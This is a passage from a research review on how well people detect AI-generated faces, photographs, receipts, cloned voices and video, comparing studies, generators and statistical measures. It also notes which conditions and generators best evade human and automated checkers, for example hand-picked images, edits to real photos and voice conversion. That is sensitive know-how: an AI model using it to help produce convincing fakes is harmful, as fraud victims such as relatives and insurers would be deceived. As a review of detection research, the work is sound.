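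For the 172 listeners, the 90% interval runs from about 52.8% to just over 55%, so it narrowly exceeds a margin of five points either side of 50%. It would fall within a six-point margin, and the same data would then show a real but negligible ability. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the margin should be chosen to fit the misuse in question. Five points might suit a fraud that needs to fool one checker once, while a fraud that must survive twenty calls with the same person would need a tighter margin.

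Average accuracy near 50% can also occur when people aren't guessing. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people, found accuracy below 50% for images and no higher than 60% for other media, and concluded that most participants "simply guess". But a person with a small sensitivity (d′) of 0.25 would score 55%, within that range. People who reliably score below 50% aren't guessing either. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants judged 62% of the real images and 80% of the synthetic ones to be real, so they were responding to some difference but misinterpreting it. An equivalence test on either d′ or accuracy would detect this, but a one-sided test for better-than-chance performance would miss it.

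### What moves a measured threshold

**Hand-picked outputs.** Kamali and colleagues' 2025 experiment used 450 generated images chosen from more than 3,000 for their realism. The researchers later generated at least 11 new images from each of 39 of the prompts, without selecting among them. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the unselected ones. Testing with hand-picked images is right for studying a fraudster who needs one convincing photograph, since the fraudster can also make dozens and keep the best, but it overestimates the danger from a bot that posts thousands of pictures unreviewed.

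**Warnings.** Unlike most victims, participants in a detection test know that some items are fake. In the same 2025 experiment, people called 63% of images fake at first, but this tendency faded after a few images. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), some viewers said an unaltered video had been digitally altered. If a test includes no real items, a researcher could mistake such suspicion for skill. A warning may also have no effect. *Deepfakes Exploring the effectiveness and unintended consequences of content warnings*, a student dissertation and so fairly weak evidence, found no gain in accuracy from labelling four deepfakes.

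**The share of fakes.** Laboratory tests usually contain about 50% fakes, while a bank might get one fake call in a thousand. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the formula for the proportion of flagged items that are really synthetic:

PPV = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

PPV is the positive predictive value, π is the share of fakes, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. If 1% of items are fake and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of real items, only 48% of its alarms are correct. At the hit and false-alarm rates Xue and colleagues measured, fewer than 2% would be correct. People whose alarms are nearly always false have good reason to stop raising them, so when fakes are rare, response bias may shift towards "real" even if d′ stays the same.

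**Compression and size.** Shrinking or compressing a picture can remove flaws that reveal it was generated. This may partly explain why StyleGAN did much better in HYPE at 64 pixels than at 1,024, though the two tests also used different collections of faces. A better-controlled experiment would show people the same images at several levels of compression. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues also cite several studies in which automated detectors became less accurate after images were cropped, resized or compressed, as social media platforms routinely do.

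Participants in the 2025 experiment caught 72% of generated images when they had one second to look, 77% with five seconds and 82% with twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds. The effect of viewing time varied widely between images, and detection of one fake rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty. Listeners in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* also judged longer clips more accurately.

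**Expertise.** Professional experience does not guarantee better detection. Kamali and colleagues tested 32 US intelligence analysts in 2024. Before training, the analysts scored 72%, while the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection from which the analysts' images were drawn. A 30-minute lesson on common flaws raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points and their sensitivity (d′) by 0.36. Their accuracy rose by 14 points on real photographs, but the estimated gain on generated images was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Generated images might therefore have fooled the trained analysts almost as easily as before, despite their better overall scores.

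### Why quality scores don't locate a threshold

Human tests are slow, so developers often rely on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image-recognition network called Inception converts each real and generated image into a list of numbers describing its features. FID then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The two μ terms are the average features of the real and generated images, and the two Σ terms are covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike.

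*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) lists several drawbacks of FID. It usually needs more than 50,000 images to be reliable, and its value can change greatly with the software used to resize them. It also combines quality and variety in one number, although variety is almost irrelevant to someone who needs a single good fake. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN with and without "truncation", a setting that keeps the generator close to its most typical outputs. Truncation raised people's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6%, yet FID got worse, from 4.4 to 13.8. Across their six sets of generated faces, the correlation between FID and the human scores was practically zero.

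When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, the distance far more closely tracked people's error rate in telling real images from generated ones. But even a score that ranks generators perfectly does not show at what value people start to accept the output as real.

Mean opinion scores don't directly measure whether people can tell real from generated media. They average listeners' or viewers' ratings of quality or naturalness, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. A voice rated 3 might easily pass as human on a bad phone line, and a picture rated 4.8 could contain one sign that it is fake that everybody notices. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues avoided questions such as "Is the image photorealistic?" because the answers record opinions rather than the ability to tell real from fake, and because participants may give the answer they think the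 researcher wants.

Preference rankings come from people choosing the better of two generated outputs. A ranking of ten models does not establish whether all of them would fool people or none would. People may also prefer a glossy, cinematic picture even when the gloss makes it recognizable as generated.

Any of these scores could help locate a threshold once researchers had calibrated it by measuring how often the relevant checkers accept outputs at several score levels, under the relevant viewing conditions. They would need to repeat the calibration regularly. *GICDM* (February 2026) still checked automatic measures against the human error rates that Stein and colleagues released in 2023, which come from generators several generations behind the current ones.

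## Images: faces, scenes and documents

Most research on generated images concerns faces, and most of those faces came from StyleGAN, a family of generative adversarial networks from NVIDIA. Newer generators can make whole scenes from a written description, and how well people spot their output varies a good deal between generators.

### Faces

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked people to tell photographs of real faces from faces made with StyleGAN2. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*, participants could barely distinguish the two and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy.

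In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those data and found that people had judged AI-generated White faces to be real more often than photographs of White people, an effect the paper calls hyperrealism. The effect did not appear for faces of other races, which PsyPost's *People worse at detecting AI faces are more confident in their ability* links to the mostly White faces in StyleGAN2's training data. Miller and colleagues then tested 124 White US residents aged 18 to 50 on White faces only. Participants judged the generated faces to be real about two-thirds of the time, according to SciTechDaily, and those who made the most errors were the most confident.

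*When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the age comparison that the University of Florida publicised in November. The researchers showed 80 faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN2, to 61 adults aged 18–37 and 86 aged 60–89. Each face appeared alone for three seconds, then stayed on screen for another three while participants rated it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Younger adults rated generated faces 0.43 on average and photographs 0.18, a small difference. Older adults rated generated faces 1.28 and photographs 0.17.

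The two age groups rated the photographs almost identically, so the older adults were more trusting of generated faces in particular, not more inclined to answer "real" in general. Participants did the task in a brain scanner, and a region that helps people notice untrustworthy faces was less active when they looked at generated ones. But activity there did not differ significantly between the age groups, so the scans don't explain why older adults were easier to fool. The researchers had discarded faces with obvious flaws and replaced every background with plain grey, so the test is a poor guide to StyleGAN2's average output.

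Washburn and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN faces seem so real because the generator favours the most common features in its training data, which makes the faces close to average and therefore familiar. Results from newer generators only partly fit this explanation. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people aged 18–30 saw faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. They were right 65% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85, and accepted about 43% of the generated faces and 74% of the photographs as real. They also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, which is consistent with the lack of hyperrealism. But the paper also cites evidence that how average a face is does not reliably predict how real it seems. And in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*,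 the images that people accepted more often than real ones came from ChatGPT, so hyperrealism isn't limited to StyleGAN.

### Training people to spot generated faces

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested people on StyleGAN3 faces, shown one at a time for up to ten seconds. Without training, ordinary participants caught about 31% of the fakes. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, caught 41%. A five-minute lesson on typical flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or a hairline that joins the face oddly, brought both groups above chance and helped them about equally. The similar gains suggest that super-recognisers had not already been relying on such flaws, since the lesson should then have helped them less.

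Other lessons of this kind have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues report that a short lesson plus feedback after every answer improved performance by about 10% in Nightingale and Farid's study. They also describe another experiment in which three kinds of training on synthetic faces produced no statistically significant improvement.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), a group led by the Australian National University, trained 45 people to attend to six overall qualities of a face instead of looking for errors. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, explains that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Everyone improved when tested on new faces, average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best performers were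 almost perfect. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause, and a Canadian team replicated the result online.

If average accuracy nearly doubled and only the best people came close to 100%, the average probably started below 50%. Hyperrealism would produce this result, because untrained people notice the symmetry and regularity but take them as signs of a real person. A viewer who is right 35% of the time would be right 65% of the time by reversing every answer, so part of the gain may come from learning to interpret the same impression in the opposite way.

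If that is how the training works, it could fail with other generators. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says that the training used StyleGAN faces and that the researchers still had to find out whether it worked on faces from other generators and how to make the benefit last. Dawel and colleagues expect overall qualities to be a more durable guide than visible errors, because they think the bias towards typical faces is built into generative AI. There is some evidence against this, since the Firefly faces were more distinctive than photographs, and in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (2026) people remembered AI faces better than real ones. Those faces would mislead someone who had learned that a forgettable face is probably fake. Users of generators that take written requests can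 also ask for unusual features, such as a crooked nose.

### Photographs of people and everyday scenes

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, built a deliberately hard test. He took the captions of 60 real photographs of men and women, ran each through Midjourney v7 several times, and kept the most realistic results. The 165 people who took the test online were right 53.8% of the time. They flagged 52% of the generated images as AI and 44% of the photographs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, so even some of the hand-picked fakes failed to fool most people. Pavão recruited most participants through his contacts and social media, and he thinks they knew more about AI than the average person.

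In the far larger experiment by Kamali and colleagues, the public did much better, scoring about 75%. Those images were also hand-picked, but they came from generators available by 2024. The newer model in Pavão's test may explain much of the difference, although that test also left out the complicated group scenes where errors are easier to find.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, also tested newer generators, without picking out the best images. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, mouldy food and parcels on doorsteps. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from the description. The researchers replaced failed generations but kept all the other images. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 images, half of them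 generated, and were right 64.8% of the time.

Results differed greatly between generators. The table's accuracy and d′ columns are calculated from the share of fakes that people flagged and the share of real photographs they flagged (35.8%).

| Generator | Fakes people flagged | Accuracy with equal numbers of real and fake | d′ | Fakes four AI models flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 56% | 0.33 | 5.9% |
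| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 58% | 0.39 | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 58% | 0.43 | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 63% | 0.68 | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 74% | 1.32 | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 79% | 1.84 | 97.6% |

In the study by Tan and colleagues, people could still tell Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures from real photographs, though not well enough to be much use. They flagged 48.5% of the Gemini pictures as fake and 35.8% of the real photographs. With roughly 220 judgements per generator, that gap is too large to put down to chance. Tan and colleagues call performance on the top two generators indistinguishable from a coin flip because people flagged about half of those fakes, but the right comparison is with how often people flagged real photographs.

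Hand-picking made pictures much harder to detect in Kamali and colleagues' work. But in Tan and colleagues' test, unselected pictures from the best generators were nearly as hard to detect as Pavão's hand-picked portraits. Tan's and Pavão's experiments used different subjects and participants, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, someone who posts thousands of unchecked pictures now has little disadvantage compared with someone who carefully chooses one.

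Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random and found that longer viewing helped. Results were mixed in the two experiments where people chose how long to look. Pavão's participants did better when they took more time, but in Tan and colleagues' test, the fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth only 61%. These two results are harder to interpret because people probably spent longest on the images they found hardest.

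### Receipts, damage and X-rays

A forged document or faked photograph of damage has to meet requirements that a portrait does not. The text has to be legible, the prices have to be believable, details across the image have to be consistent, and the damage has to look like damage that really occurs. A generator may meet one of these requirements long before it meets another.

Tan and colleagues found that people flagged 71% of the fake receipts but also 51% of the real ones. Their sensitivity (d′) for receipts was about 0.52, the lowest of the ten kinds of evidence. They examined the text, but they also treated creases, warped paper and uneven alignment as signs of a fake, though real till receipts have all of these. With damaged electronics, people were more likely to miss a fake than to flag a real photograph. They missed 43% of the fakes and flagged 31% of the real photographs.

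AI models did much better on receipts. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, caught about 88% of fake receipts, compared with 58% of all fakes. One likely reason is that text contains errors a machine can find by reading closely, so the generators may have been worse at text than at lighting and textures.

The same models failed to detect generated images of scenes that made no practical sense. One image showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models classified it as real with high confidence, while one participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes.

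Tan and colleagues tested only pictures generated from scratch. A dishonest customer can also photograph a real purchase and use AI to add a crack or some mould, leaving the rest of the picture authentic. An edited photo like this is presumably harder to detect, and it is closer to the refund scams they mention.

Neuroscience News reported in March 2026 on a study in which AI-generated X-rays were realistic enough to deceive both radiologists and leading AI models. Radiologists' expertise may not help them tell whether an X-ray is AI-generated, because they train to find disease and a generated fracture can look exactly like a real one.

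### AI models as image checkers

Companies that receive thousands of photographs a day would like software to check them. Tan and colleagues tested four models in use around the end of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. None flagged a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes, and under 6% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the best generator.

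Much of this comes from response bias. Tan and colleagues combined each model's verdict with its stated confidence to get a suspicion score. Gemini-3-Flash scored a fake as more suspicious than a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. A lower cutoff would catch more fakes but also cause some false alarms. It would be hard to set, though, because the models gave nearly all their answers a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7.

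Adding more models helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because their errors overlap. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have missed only about 10%. Three detectors built specifically for AI images did even worse, and the best caught 9% of the fakes. People and AI models made different mistakes, so using both would help, but most people and most models were both wrong on 15% of the images.

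### Which image tasks have passed a perceptual threshold

Suppose generated images pass the threshold when people's accuracy at judging single images, half of them generated, falls to 60%. StyleGAN faces have passed for untrained adults, young and old, once someone has removed the visibly flawed ones. Hand-picked Midjourney portraits have also passed. So have unselected pictures of damaged goods and similar scenes from the three best generators in Tan and colleagues' test, at least for lay people looking at small images they could not enlarge. Firefly faces had not passed for people aged 18–30, but older adults might be less accurate. If the threshold were 55%, the pictures of damaged goods would not pass.

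Training can reverse the result for StyleGAN faces, but there is no good evidence yet that it does so for the generators a fraudster would probably use today.

Accuracy on receipts is also just below 60%, even with the weaker generators included, but mainly because people judged so many real ones to be fake. They accepted only 29% of the fakes. A shop could not reject that many of its customers' real receipts. Signal detection theory predicts that a clerk with the same d′ who rejected only 10% of real receipts would accept about 78% of fake ones.

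All these figures are for single pictures. A claims handler who doubts a photograph of a cracked screen can ask for another from a different angle, and the forger then has to reproduce every crack.

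## Voices: sounding human and sounding like someone

Cloned voices have separate perceptual thresholds for general realism and for likeness to a particular person, and a clone can pass either one and fail the other. A mother might hear a clone of her son that sounds fully human and be sure it is a stranger, or recognise him in one that sounds slightly robotic. Researchers test the first threshold by asking listeners whether a voice is real or generated, and the second by asking whether two clips come from the same person.

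### Passing for a particular person

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid used ElevenLabs to clone 220 US speakers from two recordings of each. They had 304 listeners hear pairs of clips in sequence, each clip with different words, and say whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told the listeners that some voices might be generated. Each pair was either two real clips of one person, a real clip and a clone of that person, or real clips of two different people. To make the two different people harder to tell apart, the researchers used speaker-recognition software to match each speaker with the most similar voice in the collection.

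The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs from one real person, 83.3% of the pairs with a clone and 11.1% of the pairs from two similar speakers. The last figure shows that listeners weren't just answering "same" for every pair. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every real pair they heard, but only 27% did so for every pair with a clone.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a much larger test with a newer cloning system, Cartesia's Sonic 3, based on almost 125,000 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of two real recordings of one person, 59% of pairs with a clone, and 26% of pairs of different people with the same gender and a similar age and dialect. The paper emphasises that listeners rejected the clones 41% of the time. But they also rejected 31% of the genuine recordings,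 so the clones' imperfect likeness accounts for only about 10 of those 41 points.

Real recordings scored so much lower here than in the 2025 experiment probably because a person's voice varies from one interview to the next. When Tang and Groh took both clips from a single recording, 91% of answers were "same". Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips for one project, so their real pairs were presumably more alike than clips from two different interviews.

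The two results agree better when the clones are compared with the real pairs in the same experiment. On a scale where 0 is the acceptance rate for a different speaker and 100 is the rate for the real one, the clones score about 81 in the first experiment and 77 in the second. The comparison is rough, because one paper reports medians and the other averages, but it provides no evidence that the newer system came closer to the real speaker's rate.

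Tang and Groh also blended clones of two people in varying proportions, which let them adjust likeness almost directly. Listeners answered "same" 24% of the time when the target's voice made up a tenth of the blend or less. This rose to 37% at about half, 50% when the target's voice made up more than nine-tenths, and 55% for the target's voice alone. The rise is nearly linear, though the average could hide sharper steps for individual listeners, as it can for a mixed population of fraud victims. Across a large group of strangers, each gain in likeness seems to bring a modest gain in acceptance.

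*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) suggests why likeness might lag behind general realism. A model trained to keep its average error low tends to drift towards the average speaker, so its output sounds human but loses some of what makes one person's voice distinctive. This loss may affect software less than human listeners. The four best speaker-recognition programs in Tang and Groh's test matched at least 95% of clones to the right speaker.

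### Passing for human

Barrington and colleagues played a second group of 300 listeners examples of real and generated voices, then gave them one clip at a time, half of them generated. Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, so they took about 39% of the clones for real people. Clones made with the same method were therefore much more likely to pass for the right person than to pass for human, although only the second group knew to listen for AI.

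Lavan, Irvine and colleagues ran three experiments in October 2024, each with 50 UK listeners, and reported them in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The first mixed 40 human voices with 40 generic ones, which ElevenLabs had generated to match a given age, gender and accent rather than a particular person. The second mixed the same 40 human voices with their clones, and the third used all 120 voices. Each voice read one sentence. The researchers removed background noise, breaths and clicks from all the recordings because they wanted ideal examples of both human and generated voices.

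The sensitivity (d′) values in the table are calculated from the average response rates.

| Experiment | Generated voices judged human | Real voices judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 41% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 58% | 62% | 0.1 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all voices together: generic | 39% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Lavan and colleagues, all voices together: clones | 70% | 72% | 0.1 |
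| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 39% | 67% | 0.7 |

Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell clones from real people, but they did recognize the generic voices as artificial. The clones were not hyperrealistic, since listeners never judged them human more often than they did the real voices. In the third experiment, the clones averaged 63.0 out of 100 for realness and the human voices 63.8, though a few individual clones did sound more real than the people they copied. The paper also prints a d′ of 2.93 for generic voices in that experiment, which does not fit its own response rates.

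These results for clones are stronger evidence of similarity than a failure to find a difference. In both experiments with clones, the 90% confidence interval for the listeners' average d′ has an upper limit of about 0.2, which corresponds to 54% accuracy for an unbiased listener. The clones would therefore pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points either side of guessing. The interval accounts for chance differences between listeners but not between voices, so the results might differ with another 40 speakers.

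Whether a voice sounds human also depends on the other voices listeners hear. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside generic voices, but only 62% of the time alongside clones. Good fakes apparently made people doubt the real voices.

The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study probably did better because the clips they heard had not been cleaned up. The six clips that every listener identified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and "um"s. Lavan and colleagues removed much of this from their clips. They also gave the cloning tool about four minutes of audio from each speaker, which may have produced better clones.

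Spontaneous speech seems to help listeners too. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% on scripted clips and 77% on unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. They suggest that someone who doubts a caller should ask open-ended questions.

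### What a phone call changes

A traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies. This should lower both thresholds, because it hides flaws in a fake and some of the detail that identifies a speaker, and it also makes genuine callers sound worse. There is little direct evidence of this effect. Barrington and colleagues used audio with 44,000 samples a second, Lavan and colleagues used about 22,000, and Tang and Groh used 16,000, compared with 8,000 on a traditional line. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which the quality of synthetic audio affected how well people recognised it, but that does not show how a phone line affects real and cloned voices together. If the expected effect is real, the laboratory figures understate how easily people are fooled on the phone.

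Live conversation should raise the threshold for sounding human, because the voice has to answer at the right moment and react to what it hears. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine spoken AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked 397 players of an online game whether the second speaker in each recording was human. The AI systems passed as human 7% to 31% of the time, while real people passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

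The systems came close to human ratings for logic and memory but did worse on rhythm, emotion and the small hesitations of ordinary talk. Synthetic dialogues made from prepared scripts passed as human more often than most of the live systems, which suggests that holding a conversation was a separate problem from producing a human-sounding voice. These systems date from 2025, and current ones may do better. The researchers evened out the pauses between speakers, so the judges could not use slow replies as a clue.

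*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes video conversations between people and AI agents. Afterwards, 80.5% of the people said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and 1% said they had never realised. The voice's tone and pattern were the second most common giveaway, after unnatural movement. These percentages probably overstate how well people would detect an AI on a voice call, because the participants could see a face and learned from the question that they had been talking to an AI.

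A fraudster can avoid much of this problem with voice conversion, because a person then supplies the replies and their timing.

Emotion could make a fake voice easier or harder to detect. A sobbing voice needs wide swings in pitch and rhythm, and Li and colleagues found that the AI systems were bad at these. But distress also distorts a real voice, so a frightened parent may accept a poor likeness.

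Bhatti and colleagues tested calm and urgent readings of four scam scripts, and listeners correctly told AI voices from human ones only 37.5% of the time. The paper puts d′ near zero, but an unbiased listener with that accuracy would have a d′ of about −0.6, because the listeners tended to take the AI voices for human and the human voices for AI. The experiment had only two AI voices and two human readers, and the readers had to perform "uh"s and "um"s written into the script, which they may have done badly. With only sixteen clips, the experiment can't settle whether urgency makes a fake more convincing.

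### Accents and other languages

Generators should produce worse voices in languages for which they have less training data, which would leave speakers of smaller languages better protected for a while. Most of the evidence from outside English is about Mandarin, which has plenty of data. Sun and colleagues cite a large experiment in which listeners caught about 73% of fakes and did equally well in English and Mandarin, but the experiment used only one speaker in each language.

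Accent has a clearer effect. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech and Their Voice Clones*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. On a five-point scale of similarity to the original speaker, 67 native listeners rated the clones of accented speakers lower. The difference was significant for AnyVoice and MiniMax but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got the lowest similarity ratings overall.

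Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real speakers, especially when the speaker had a strong accent. Yang and colleagues think the systems may be smoothing the accent away, which would make the speech clearer but less faithful to the speaker. Their results may understate how much of a problem this is for impersonators, because the researchers excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers. Those listeners are the most likely to notice a missing accent, and they would usually include a victim's family.

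A weakened accent matters much less to someone posing as a stranger. It may even help if the victim finds the caller easier to understand.

### Listeners who know the speaker

Familiarity with a speaker should make a clone harder to pass off, but it may also make listeners more willing to accept one. Tang and Groh note that people tend to hear two recordings of an unfamiliar speaker as two different people, and that they do this less when they know the speaker. A mother knows how her son sounds when he is tired or has a cold, so she accepts a wider range of genuine recordings, and she might extend the same tolerance to a clone.

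Lavan and colleagues expect the first effect to be stronger, at least for partners and close friends, because people have detailed and reliable memories of those voices. They tested only strangers' voices, but *Hello, It's Me* supports their prediction, since it found that knowing the speaker well helped people spot fakes. Friends and relatives did find the cloned calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* persuasive, but those calls also seemed to come from a trusted number, which probably made people listen less critically.

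In Tang and Groh's test with public figures, listeners picked the right name from a list of four in only about 22% of trials, and knowing a celebrity's voice from interviews is different from knowing a brother's. The identity threshold for close relatives, on which cloned-relative scams depend, is therefore poorly measured.

### Has cloning crossed the "indistinguishable threshold"?

Lyu wrote in January 2026 that voice cloning had crossed this threshold. He said clones had natural intonation, emotion, pauses and breathing, but he did not cite a listening test.

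Lavan and colleagues' results, which predate Lyu's claim by more than a year, support it for short, cleaned-up recordings of unfamiliar people reading aloud. The case is weaker for less tidy speech. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were right about 64% of the time overall, which is far from reliable but clearly better than guessing, though clones may well have improved since then. In a survey that reviews listening tests, Lyu, Sun and Yang more cautiously call unaided detection "unreliable".

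The claim does not hold for likeness. In Tang and Groh's test, published ten months after Lyu's article, listeners still accepted clones less often than genuine recordings of the same person. The spoken AI systems of 2025 had not crossed any such threshold in conversation either, though they were not designed to copy anyone's voice.

When strangers are asked to match a voice to a recording of a public figure, about seven in ten accept another genuine recording and six in ten accept the clone, a gap that an impersonator may not need to close.

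## Video: short clips and live calls

A video gives viewers more to check than a photograph or a voice recording. A face has to stay consistent from frame to frame and move like a real one. Objects have to obey physics, so a tomato should come apart when a knife goes through it. Any sound has to match the picture and arrive at the right moment. Every extra second is another chance for the generator to make a mistake. In a live call, the face also has to respond to the other person.

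Motion and sound helped people surprisingly little in the experiments of a few years ago. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared images, audio, silent video and video with sound. The 1,276 North American participants scrolled through the items at the speed they would browse social media. All the fakes dated from before 2024, and the fake videos were mostly face swaps, generated heads and altered lip movements. Participants correctly judged whether items were real or fake for 49.4% of the images, 50.7% of the silent videos, 53.7% of the audio clips and 54.5% of the videos with sound.

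Motion alone therefore made almost no difference. Sound seemed to help, since accuracy on the same 30 clips was 50.7% without it and 55.9% with it. But participants chose between two answers for silent clips and four for clips with sound (all real, fake picture, fake sound, or both fake). Guessing would give different scores in the two versions, so the benefit of sound is unclear. The most convincing clip was a face swap between a German newsreader and a comedian, posted on YouTube in 2022. According to CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, 75.8% of participants thought it was authentic.

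A more recent experiment found a much larger advantage for video. According to the University of Florida (2026), participants did no better than chance on photographs of faces but judged about two-thirds of videos correctly, apparently by noticing small inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. Cooke and colleagues had asked their participants to work at browsing speed, which may partly explain why they found a smaller advantage.

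### Runway's test of five-second clips

Runway's *The Turing Reel* reports a January 2026 test of a newer generator. Runway, which sells video generators, showed 1,043 people 20 five-second clips each. Ten were stock footage. For the other ten, Runway gave its Gen-4.5 model the first frame of a stock clip and let it generate the rest, with no second attempts. Participants judged the clips one at a time and were right in 57.1% of cases.

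Runway's headline result is that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell real clips from generated ones. Participants counted as reliable only if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, the lowest score that is significantly better than guessing for one person. Ninety-nine people, or 9.5%, did so. But a lower score doesn't show that someone can't tell the clips apart, because a viewer whose true accuracy was 70% would score below 15 in 58% of such tests.

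If all 1,043 people had been guessing, about 22 would have scored 15 or more by luck. If they had all shared a true accuracy of 57.1%, about 83 would have. The actual figure of 99 is slightly higher, so some people may be better than others, but the result mostly fits a weak ability that most people share. Nine-tenths of them can't have been guessing, because the average would then have been at most 55%, even if everyone else had got every clip right.

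Participants accepted as real 44% of the generated clips and 58% of the real ones, a d′ of about 0.36. Runway had a commercial interest in a low score and published the test the same week it released the feature, but it did not select the best clips, which would probably have fooled more people. Viewers were most accurate on clips of people, which impersonation requires, at 58–65%. Their accuracy was only 45–47% for animals and architecture.

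### Text, starting images and the choice of generator

Gen-4.5 started from a real frame. In *Synthetic Realities*, clips made from a still image were much easier to catch than those made from text, at 79% against 43%, with outpainted clips in between at 49%. The experiment had only six clips for each method, so one clip with an obvious flaw could change the average considerably. Each method also used a different model (Veo 3 for text, LTX Video for still images and Wan VACE for outpainting), so the gap might have come entirely from the models.

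The paper also describes a general bias towards assuming that clips are AI-generated, but its figures don't support this. Viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and 57% of the generated ones, which is slightly less than half of all clips.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) gave three generators both kinds of input to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They recognised 76.0% of the real clips and caught 52.6% of the fakes, although the counts for individual generators work out to 51.1%. The table's last column averages the share of fakes caught with the 76.0% for real clips.

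| Generator | Made from | Fakes people caught | Accuracy with equal numbers of real and fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 76% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% | 76% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 67% |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% | 64% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 62% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Image | 46.0% | 61% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 61% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% | 59% |
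| Wan 2.2 | Image | 33.6% | 55% |
| LTX 2.3 | Image | 25.2% | 51% |

With LTX and Wan 2.2, clips that began from a real frame were much harder to catch than clips made from text, but with HunyuanVideo there was no clear difference. The LTX and Wan 2.2 results are the opposite of the earlier one, where the clips that viewers caught 79% of the time came from an older LTX model. A real first frame gives the generator a real face in a real room, which presumably helps once the model can animate them without visible errors.

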